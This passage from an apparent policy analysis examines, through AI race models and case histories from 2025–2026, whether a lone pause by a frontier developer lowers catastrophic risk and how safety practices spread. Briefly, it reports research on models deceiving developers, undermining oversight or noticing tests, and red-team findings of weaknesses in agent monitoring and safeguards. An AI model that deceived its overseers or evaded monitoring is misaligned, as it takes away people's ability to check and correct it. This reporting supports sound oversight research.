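| 0.1 | 0.5 | Follower | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | Follower | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 (equilibrium) | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Follower | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | Follower | 0.4 | 60% |

With a small gap, a little extra restraint makes things slightly worse, because the leader loses and the follower wins with less safety. A lot of restraint makes things much better, because the follower no longer has to hurry. With a large gap, any extra restraint does harm. The leader could already afford to be fairly safe, and the follower has to cut many corners to get past it. Full restraint lowers the risk only if

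Δ < e ÷ (1 + e)

which is about 0.44 here.

A company with a large lead is best placed to take extra precautions, but only up to the point where it would lose that lead. Giving up first place does the most harm when the lead is large. A company that is barely ahead wins with so little safety that its falling behind would make almost no difference to the world.

When the gap is small, the leader even gains by committing to full safety. It gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 when the follower wins, compared with 0.125 from winning the race. But the commitment has to be binding. Otherwise, once the follower has raised its safety level to 0.9, the leader could retake first place with a level just under 1, and the follower would cut corners again.

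If the follower holds back, risk falls whatever the size of the gap. In the small-gap case, for example, if the follower commits to a safety level of 0.5, the leader can win with a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops from 87.5% to 40%.

Two changes to the model bring back the harm that Anthropic fears. The first is a rival that takes no precautions whatever the leader does. The leader can then raise its safety level as far as Δ, the gap between them, and still win. If it goes further, the rival wins and disaster is certain. With a gap of 0.1, crossing that line adds only 10 percentage points of risk, because the leader already had a 90% chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 0.6, the leader's chance was 40%, so crossing the line adds 60 points.

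The second is the presence of a third team. If the leader withdraws, the new leader has to stay ahead of the third team, so its safety is at most its lead over that team divided by *e*. Suppose the first gap is 0.1 and the leader commits to full safety. If the third team is 0.4 behind the second, the chance of disaster falls from 87.5% to 50%. If it is 0.1 behind, nothing changes. If it is only 0.05 behind, the risk rises to 94%. Restraint by the leader alone therefore lowers the risk when the new leader would have a larger lead than the old one had. Anthropic was in that position in October 2026, although OpenAI's lead over the next developer was too small to add much safety.

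### When luck helps decide the winner

In the basic model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins, which is why small changes in safety have such drastic effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a lottery. A team's net performance is still capability minus safety, *k* = *x* − *s*, but its chance of winning is

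P₁ = e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The decisiveness *m* measures how reliably better performance wins. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches the certainty assumed in the basic model.

The lottery gives a simple test for lone restraint. If only the winner can cause a disaster, total risk is

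R = P₁(1 − s₁) + P₂(1 − s₂)

Suppose the first team becomes slightly safer while the second team's safety stays the same. Its own AI becomes less dangerous, but it also passes some of its chance of winning to its rival. Differentiating R with respect to *s₁* shows that total risk rises only if

m × P₂ × (s₁ − s₂) > 1

A small step towards safety by one team can raise the risk only if the race is highly decisive, the rival is likely to win, and the rival is much less careful. If the two teams start out equally careful, such a step always lowers the risk.

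In a hypothetical race, a careful team with a safety level of 0.5 faces an equally capable rival with a level of 0.3. The careful team then raises its level to 0.7.

| Decisiveness | Careful team's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls from 45% to 40% | Falls from 61% to 54% |
| 10 | Falls from 12% to 2% | Rises from 68% to 69% |

The same test applies to the invented firms from the start, which are equally likely to win. The careful firm has a 10% chance of mishandling a dangerous capability, and its rival has a 15% chance. Restraint by the careful firm raises total risk only if *m* is above 40, the level at which each extra percentage point of safety cuts its odds of winning by a third. If the rival's chance of failure were 50%, restraint would raise total risk once each point cut those odds by about 5%. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the firm that takes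 its place is much more dangerous, or if even slight caution greatly lowers the odds of winning. The first condition is hard to meet for a short pause, because the differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are modest.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar lottery for two countries and lets one declare a moratorium while the other races. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. If the race is even and uncertainty is moderate (σ = 0.15), the country that holds back still wins 27% of the time. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, its moratorium cuts the total risk from 15% to 11%. This result depends on both countries being equally careful when they race, so it doesn't address the worry that a more reckless rival would take the lead.

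Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting teams know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Closely matched teams cut corners when they learn how close they are, but this gains them less when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

### When safer technology leads to riskier choices

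A company that pauses might spend the time on safety research and publish what it learns. Whether that lowers the risk depends on how rivals use the new methods. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.

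A safety advance makes each version of a technology less dangerous, but it also makes states more tempted to use the strongest, riskiest versions. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and found that it can outweigh the direct benefit when states were not yet using those versions. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always help. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they were already willing to accept the risk.

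The model also complicates the finding that close races are dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance even when it cuts corners, that state holds off on deploying, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles to get back into the race, and the risk falls if it catches up. A pause by the leader narrows the gap in both cases. In the first, it could lead the state behind to deploy, and in the second, it would make that state less likely to gamble.

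*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise found that falling behind pushed players towards taking risks. The opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round also influenced whether players made unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a leader's pause could ease the pressure on its rivals, but the leader might abandon its restraint once it fell behind. The evidence is weak, because the races were short, the researchers had not registered these analyses in advance, and a disaster hurt only the player who took the risk.

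### Is holding back ever in a company's own interest?

Whether rivals match a pause depends on the kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so a rival would keep racing even if one side paused. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the competition for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) has this structure, partly because one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Many other models describe a coordination problem, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to.

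The difference depends partly on whether a company's own choice can affect the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out of the decision to go first. Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* and does the same harm *D* no matter who wins. Going first is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and coming second is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*, where *W* and *L* are the rewards for winning and losing. The advantage of going first is therefore (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*), which doesn't depend on *D*. If holding back lowers *p*, *D* matters again, and a large enough *D* makes restraint worthwhile.

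Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used no formal model and focused on what makes developers willing to cooperate, such as trust and a shared stake in the outcome. A small example shows why trust matters. Suppose a company gets a payoff of 4 if both companies hold back, 3 if it races against one that holds back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

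*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and co-authors, asks when outside rules would help. Teams that follow safety procedures move at speed 1, and teams that ignore them move at a higher speed *s* but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Call the chance of that setback *p*, and suppose that the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe teams share the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if

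p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, however. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be either kind should be safe only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, these thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Between them, a rule helps because teams cut corners even though all would be better off if everyone chose safety. Above 78%, teams choose safety without a rule, and below 33%, a rule would slow useful work for too little benefit. One safe team achieves nothing in this game, because the unsafe team wins and runs the same risk as before. But in the model, a setback harms only the team that cut corners. If it could harm everyone, a rule would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

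### What happens when rivals can see the pause

The models so far give each team one choice or a fixed strategy, so they can't show how a rival reacts when a leader stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each keep scaling up until they decide to stop for good. Each step forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The paper assumes that AI models already built are harmless and that a firm can keep selling them after it stops.

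When one firm stops, the other weighs the danger of continuing alone against what it would gain. Suppose another month of development would raise its profits by 3%. It stops too if that month carries a 4% chance of disaster, but continues if the chance is only 2%. So a visible pause by one firm works when the danger is great enough to stop a selfish rival, and the first firm can foresee whether it will work.

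That conclusion requires firms to see a stop immediately and to trust each other to act rationally. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may never stop, which makes a disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the type that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

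In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, and the race has no finish line. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady speed *g*, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the most capable AI system stays within what society can handle, and the danger grows as the system moves further beyond that level. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

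By racing instead of keeping pace with safety, a firm gains 1 − *g* extra units of capability per unit of time. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. Comparing these gains with the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive during a race) gives three cases:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms prefer a joint race, and the authors find no equilibrium in which they keep pace with safety for good.
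- Between the two values, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. What each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, the danger is so great that always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case in which the leader slows to a safe pace and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a short safe period but loses its lead, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The pause doesn't raise the danger in either case, because the rival was already going as fast as it could.

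Secret models make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. If firms agree to go only as fast as society's ability to cope improves, and that is half of top speed, a firm that hides its newest model for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. When the danger is in the middle range, keeping to the agreed pace is an equilibrium only if cheating is discovered soon enough. Outside evaluators who can see a company's internal models would speed up discovery, which is a reason to favour embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has begun to work with.

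### AI-assisted research, open weights and more than one source of danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) built a model closer to the industry of late 2026. Three equal labs divide their chips between customers, capability research and safety research. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During the race, research becomes ten times as productive, and each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A loss of control at any lab ruins all three.

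In Gan's model, each of three labs weighs the benefit of arriving a month earlier against the danger. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals, and it hopes to take the commercial prize from them. In the baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule binding all three labs, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the month. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

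Gan then held one lab to a lower share of research and let the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's share of chips for research | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary race) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab that nearly stops lowers risk by 18 points, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. That is small compared with the rule's effect but large for a single company. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so most of the benefit comes from removing one of three sources of danger. Even if both rivals had put every spare chip into research in response, risk would have been about 68%, still lower than before.

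Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the prize and the number of labs. A rival whose chances improve has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. In a crowded field, though, it may also move from an outside chance to a real one, which makes speed more valuable. For a small act of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

prize ÷ value a lab keeps even if it loses > N(N − 2)

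where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs the rival always slows. With three the prize has to be more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with five more than 15 times. A lone pause is therefore likelier to make rivals speed up when there are many of them.

These results depend on the assumption in Gan's model that safety researchers keep learning while capability research slows, so that each later model is better understood when it arrives. Without that learning, slowing down would raise the risk because it would only prolong the time spent with dangerous models. The table is a guide to proportions rather than a forecast, since its starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also treats the three labs as equally careful, so it leaves out the part of Anthropic's argument about less careful developers taking its place.

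The risk also depends on the number of labs. In Gan's baseline, it is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. If a company leaves and its chips stay out of the race, the remaining firms may have room to be safer.

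In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its findings, no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. They arrive late, leave out much of the developer's knowledge and reach foreign rivals. The model also does not include criminals who download the weights. Still, these releases help show why pausing alone harms a lab less when discoveries spread quickly, since it has less of a lead to lose.

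### One winner, one finish line and one price for safety

Much of the harm from lone restraint in these models comes from the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. With the invented firms' 10% and 15% chances of failure, the careful firm's exit then raises total risk from 12.5% to 15%. But if both firms will reach the capability and either could cause the disaster independently, total risk starts at

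1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

and the careful firm's exit lowers it to 15%.

Reality may fall between these two cases, because a firm that develops advanced AI safely might build defences against the next firm's AI. Let *d* be the share of the second firm's disasters that the first would prevent. The careful firm's exit then raises total risk only if *d* is above about 77%. If the rival's chance of failure is 40% instead of 15%, the threshold drops to 29%. Anyone who argues that a careful company must stay ahead therefore needs to explain how it would use its lead to protect everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters, because each side leaves the precautions to the other.

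It is also doubtful that the race has a finish line, since companies that lost the lead have often regained it. If no single moment settles the race, a company that pauses loses some months of profit and influence, which it may recover. There could still be a finish line at the point where AI takes over AI research, if the first company to reach it could gain a permanent lead.

The price of safety varies most of all. Suppose one unit of safety costs φ units of speed instead of exactly one. Repeating the derivation from the basic model gives

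leader's safety = Δ ÷ (φe)

so halving the price doubles the safety a leader can afford. Some precautions have been cheap, such as the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which did not keep it from ranking first. Carelessness can cost time too, as the training pauses after the summer's break-ins showed. But if making a very capable model safe takes an extra year or two, as Amodei has suggested it might, that safety would cost far more than any company's lead.

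### When restraint by one developer helps

The table brings together the conditions from the models. They interact, so a single entry in the right-hand column does not settle the matter.

| Condition | Lone restraint tends to lower total risk if | It tends to raise total risk if |
|---|---|---|
| How the rival chooses its precautions | It takes more care when the pressure eases | It takes few precautions whatever others do |
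| The leader's margin | It is small, so the leader was cutting corners anyway | It is large enough to pay for real safety, and the pause uses it up |
| The next rival behind the successor | It is far behind | It is close behind |
| Difference in care between the leader and its successor | Small | Large |
| Role of luck in who gets there first | Large | Small |
| Who can cause the disaster | Anyone who reaches the capability | Only the first, or the first can protect against the rest |
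| Rivals' speed | They slow down, which is likelier with few rivals and a great danger that all of them recognise | They speed up, which is likelier with many rivals |
| Use of the extra time | Safety knowledge grows | Nobody learns anything, and dangerous models stay in use for longer |

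## Must a developer lead in order to spread safety practices?

In most race models, developers adjust their care to the danger and the competition. They can also copy one another, which gives Anthropic a further reason to stay in front. It expected a careful company at the frontier to make its competitors more careful too, an idea Amodei calls the "race to the top". If falling behind ended that influence, a pause would do harm through the response effect as well as the transfer effect.

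### How safety practices might spread

In the November essay, Amodei describes several ways this could happen. Competitors can adopt safety techniques that a company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes other employers to match those practices. Published risk analyses help society oversee the industry, and a company can argue for better laws.

Amodei's most detailed example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

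This account comes from someone with a strong interest in the strategy, and it gives no example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Competitors who know about Amodei's request may also discount what they hear.

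Customers can push developers toward stronger or weaker safety practices. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in an October post that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. The Pentagon dropped Claude over Anthropic's limits on military use. Customers have good reason to demand practices that protect their own data, but less reason to want safeguards that keep them from harming other people.

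Constantin paraphrases the October post as saying that the strategy only works for a company at the frontier. In November, Amodei made the weaker claim that the race to the top works better for the leading company, adding in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others.

The hiring figures suggest that a developer can attract engineers without leading. In 2025 Anthropic was winning engineers from OpenAI, although OpenAI led Epoch's index for most of that year. A developer that falls far behind may have more trouble, since Google DeepMind found it harder to attract and keep staff as it lost ground.

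### Safety frameworks after 2023

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea came from METR itself, which does not develop frontier models. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, 12 companies had frameworks, and Williams and Freund write that many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

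Anthropic wasn't leading when it set this example. OpenAI led Epoch's index for the rest of 2023 after GPT-4 came out, so any company it may have copied was behind it.

Government pressure explains much of the later adoption of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, which fits a response to the deadline better than gradual imitation. *Two Anthropics* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI and Google also developed their frameworks in parallel under similar pressure, rather than copying Anthropic. The British government had already asked developers about their safety policies in 2023. Imitation is most plausible for OpenAI, which published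 its framework three months after Anthropic and well before the Seoul summit.

Of the 20 companies that publicly promised governments they would publish a safety framework, only 12 had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

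The companies that did publish frameworks left out different parts, as METR found.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, xAI, Naver, Cohere |
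| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The figure of eight overstates how many companies had firmly committed to pause. Two months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Several also measured their own risk against their competitors', which could lead all of them to loosen their standards together.

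By July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The other four companies with conditions for halting development, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia, were not among the leading developers. Several companies had therefore adopted the commitment that would have been hardest to keep, but those where it mattered most had then weakened or abandoned it.

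Companies can be reluctant to copy a safety practice even when it costs little. Appointing a senior officer for risk is cheap, for example, but it can limit what other executives are free to do. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such an officer in any detail. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, and the remaining eight got no credit for one. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 54%, three times the median.

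### A technique for blocking weapons requests

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, as its policy required. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked both users' requests and the model's answers and blocked dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. OpenAI led Epoch's index at that time too, so Anthropic again set an example without being in the lead.

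Other companies may have reached the same solution without copying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out the models having crossed a danger threshold. Under their own frameworks, these developers would have needed stronger safeguards.

Government pressure explains the spread of classifiers less than it explains the spread of frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it does not require them to use classifiers. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains, the law lets companies design their own risk management, which officials can then check.

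Strong safeguards have also spread slowly. In July 2026, 14 months after Anthropic activated its own, FAR.AI's attacks failed against OpenAI's model but still succeeded against Google's and xAI's. *Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. Safeguards have spread more slowly than capabilities, since rivals have typically matched the leading model in 96 days. Safety frameworks have spread faster than capabilities did at the time. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, while rivals took almost a year to match GPT-4, though a policy document is much easier to produce than a frontier model.

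### Letting outside evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators access like an employee's. The two companies were nearly level at the time, so the case offers little evidence about whether a developer's rank affects the spread of its safety practices.

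The developers kept their promises to different degrees. In October, Anthropic brought in six METR employees and gave them company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes the access as equivalent to an employee's.

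OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, but on narrower terms. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another group would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme as a credible start that nobody forced on OpenAI.

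OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise when it announced the agreements. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says called for similar steps across the industry. Government pressure therefore explains what OpenAI did in November at least as well as Anthropic's example does. It explains Altman's promise less well, because he made it on the same day that Fortune reported Anthropic's promise.

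The practice had also begun before either company made its promise. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test in July and August of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI gave one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, access to its internal code, and they found several new weaknesses.

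The summer's break-ins gave companies another reason to accept more scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Altman's quick promise still suggests that OpenAI did not want to look less careful than Anthropic, but the narrower programme that followed suggests that companies can copy a promise more easily than they can carry it out.

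In all three cases, Anthropic was at or near the frontier but did not clearly need first place. The cases are good evidence that a company a few months behind can influence its rivals, but they don't show whether a company two years behind could. Being among the leaders may matter more for writing common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company that had fallen far behind might have less say in the body's decisions.

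### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic's policy warns that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Researchers may need access to very capable models, but they don't have to work for the company that builds them. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how well public models do tasks relevant to AI research. The table compares the access that outside groups have needed.

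| Outside group | What it studied | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Skills relevant to AI research | Public models |
| UK AI Security Institute | How far open-weight models lag in hacking ability | Published weights, and closed models for comparison |
| UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | Kimi K3's hacking ability | K3, and American models with their safeguards switched off |
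| METR | Risks from AI agents used inside four companies | The companies' best internal models and their raw reasoning |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Internal code, documents and interviews with about a dozen staff |
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own oversight | Four months inside the company |

A company that had paused could still do research that needs only public models or published weights. It could also study the internals of its own models, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. After a six-month pause, its best model would still be useful for many experiments. Amodei has argued that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from current models, so a paused company would not soon run out of useful work.

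A safety-focused developer would find it harder to do research inside other AI companies, because they are its competitors. OpenAI, for example, would probably be more reluctant to show its code to Anthropic than to a non-profit. Apollo Research argues that such access matters because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and because models may notice that they are being tested.

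Outsiders also have to persuade a company to act on what they find, and they sometimes succeed. For example, METR made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on its open-weight gpt-oss model and published details of OpenAI's follow-up. A frontier developer, by contrast, can apply a new method to its own best model without asking anyone.

A careful company near the frontier can also give outsiders more access than its competitors do, which makes it harder for those competitors to claim that such access is impractical. If Anthropic fell far behind, METR could still work with OpenAI, but OpenAI would face less pressure to give it much access. This is a better argument for having a careful company near the frontier than the claim that safety research would otherwise stop, though the company doesn't have to be first for the argument to hold.

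### Would a pause persuade anyone?

A pause might spread to other companies. Supporters of a public pause imagine Anthropic stopping capability research for about three months, letting outsiders verify that it had stopped, and asking competitors to join. They think OpenAI and Google would then have to explain why they were carrying on, and politicians would see that Anthropic meant its warnings. They point out that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute.

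Being in first place probably matters more for a developer calling for a halt than for one publishing a safety framework. A leader that stops development gives up something valuable, and nobody can dismiss its call for a halt as an attempt to catch up. A company in fifth place would get less attention, and people would be more likely to suspect its motives. But a leader loses this advantage if it pauses for so long that others overtake it.

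Opponents reply that a company can send this signal only once. If nobody follows, the company will have fallen behind for nothing, and people may take its next warning less seriously. Its rivals may find it easier to raise money and recruit, and the public may decide that the company was deluded.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to persuade people without clear evidence. It had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

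If a pause can work as a signal only once, timing matters. Let *q* be the chance that it would persuade others today, and *Q* the chance that it would do so after stronger evidence appeared. Let *s* be the chance that this evidence arrives while the company still has a position worth giving up and there is still time to act. Pausing now is the better choice if

q > s × Q

If a pause has a 10% chance of working now and would have a 40% chance later, the company should wait only if *s* is above 25%. Waiting is risky because the event that convinces everyone could be the catastrophe itself. The summer's break-ins also gave Anthropic some of the evidence it had lacked in February, which weakens the case for waiting longer.

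The signal can probably also work more than once. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced more than one partial pause or delay in 2026, and the later announcements still attracted attention. A company could start with a short pause with a fixed end date, then extend or repeat it. But the company gives up less in a short pause, so the signal is less convincing.

### What the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show

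After both companies paused some training that summer, their chief executives and Elon Musk said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. It adds that the proposals depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation, and that President Trump pushed back.

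These events show that close competitors can hold back at about the same time without a law forcing them to, but not that one company's restraint caused the other's. OpenAI's first pause came before Anthropic disclosed its own, and the summer's break-ins gave each company a reason to stop regardless of what the other did.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. A similar delay announced by OpenAI or Google, without a new incident or law to explain it, would be much stronger evidence that restraint can spread.

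### Leading also speeds up the race

Amodei says the leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The leader's models give competitors something to copy and put pressure on them to catch up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top on safety, and that it draws competitors into both races. This is a poor trade-off for anyone who thinks Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, especially since a company can promote good practice from second place.

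*Two Anthropics* adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for revenue and contracts. The hiring argument suggests the opposite, since companies have more reason to match an employer that is taking their recruits. Which effect is larger may depend on whether a practice helps a company recruit or costs it sales.

Anthropic says in its defence that it has not always used its lead to go as fast as it could. Constantin reports that Amodei listed nine decisions in the October post that had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic already had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. Amodei thinks this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Holding back a release reduces the pressure on rivals, but less so if they know that the model exists and that its owner is using it for research.

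The invented firms from earlier can show how much is at stake if a company loses influence by falling behind. Suppose that the rival would have a 20% chance of mishandling a dangerous capability if left to itself, but the careful firm's example lowers this to 15%. The careful firm then slows down, its chance of being first falls from 50% to 20%, and it keeps only a share *w* of its influence. Total risk, in percent, becomes

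0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 5w) = 18 − 4w

| Influence the careful firm keeps | Total risk | Rise from 12.5% before it slowed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 1.5 |
| Three-quarters | 15% | 2.5 |
| Half | 16% | 3.5 |
| None | 18% | 5.5 |

Losing all its influence would do more harm than the change in who is likely to be first. The cases above suggest that a company that stays near the frontier keeps much of its influence. If the firm kept three-quarters of its influence, and a less hurried race made both firms 2.5 percentage points less likely to mishandle the capability, the pause would not raise total risk.

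When the leading companies are very close, being first makes less difference both to how fast the frontier moves and to how safety practices spread. If every company keeps its usual pace, a leader one month ahead brings the frontier forward by only a month. If it fell a month behind, it could still publish its methods, compete for the same recruits and give the same evaluators access.

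## Does a rule that binds every domestic developer solve the problem?

If a law slowed every American developer by the same amount, none of them could take the lead by ignoring it. In the earlier example of developers A to D, a six-month pause by A alone delayed the frontier by only two months, because B took over. A law that stopped all four for six months would keep them in the same order and delay the frontier by the full six months.

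An equal delay doesn't change any developer's chance of being first, so the transfer effect among them is zero. Total risk then depends on whether they become more careful, which should be easier when no domestic rival can overtake them. In Gan's model, limiting every lab's research to 10% of its chips lowered the risk about three times as much as limiting only one lab's research.

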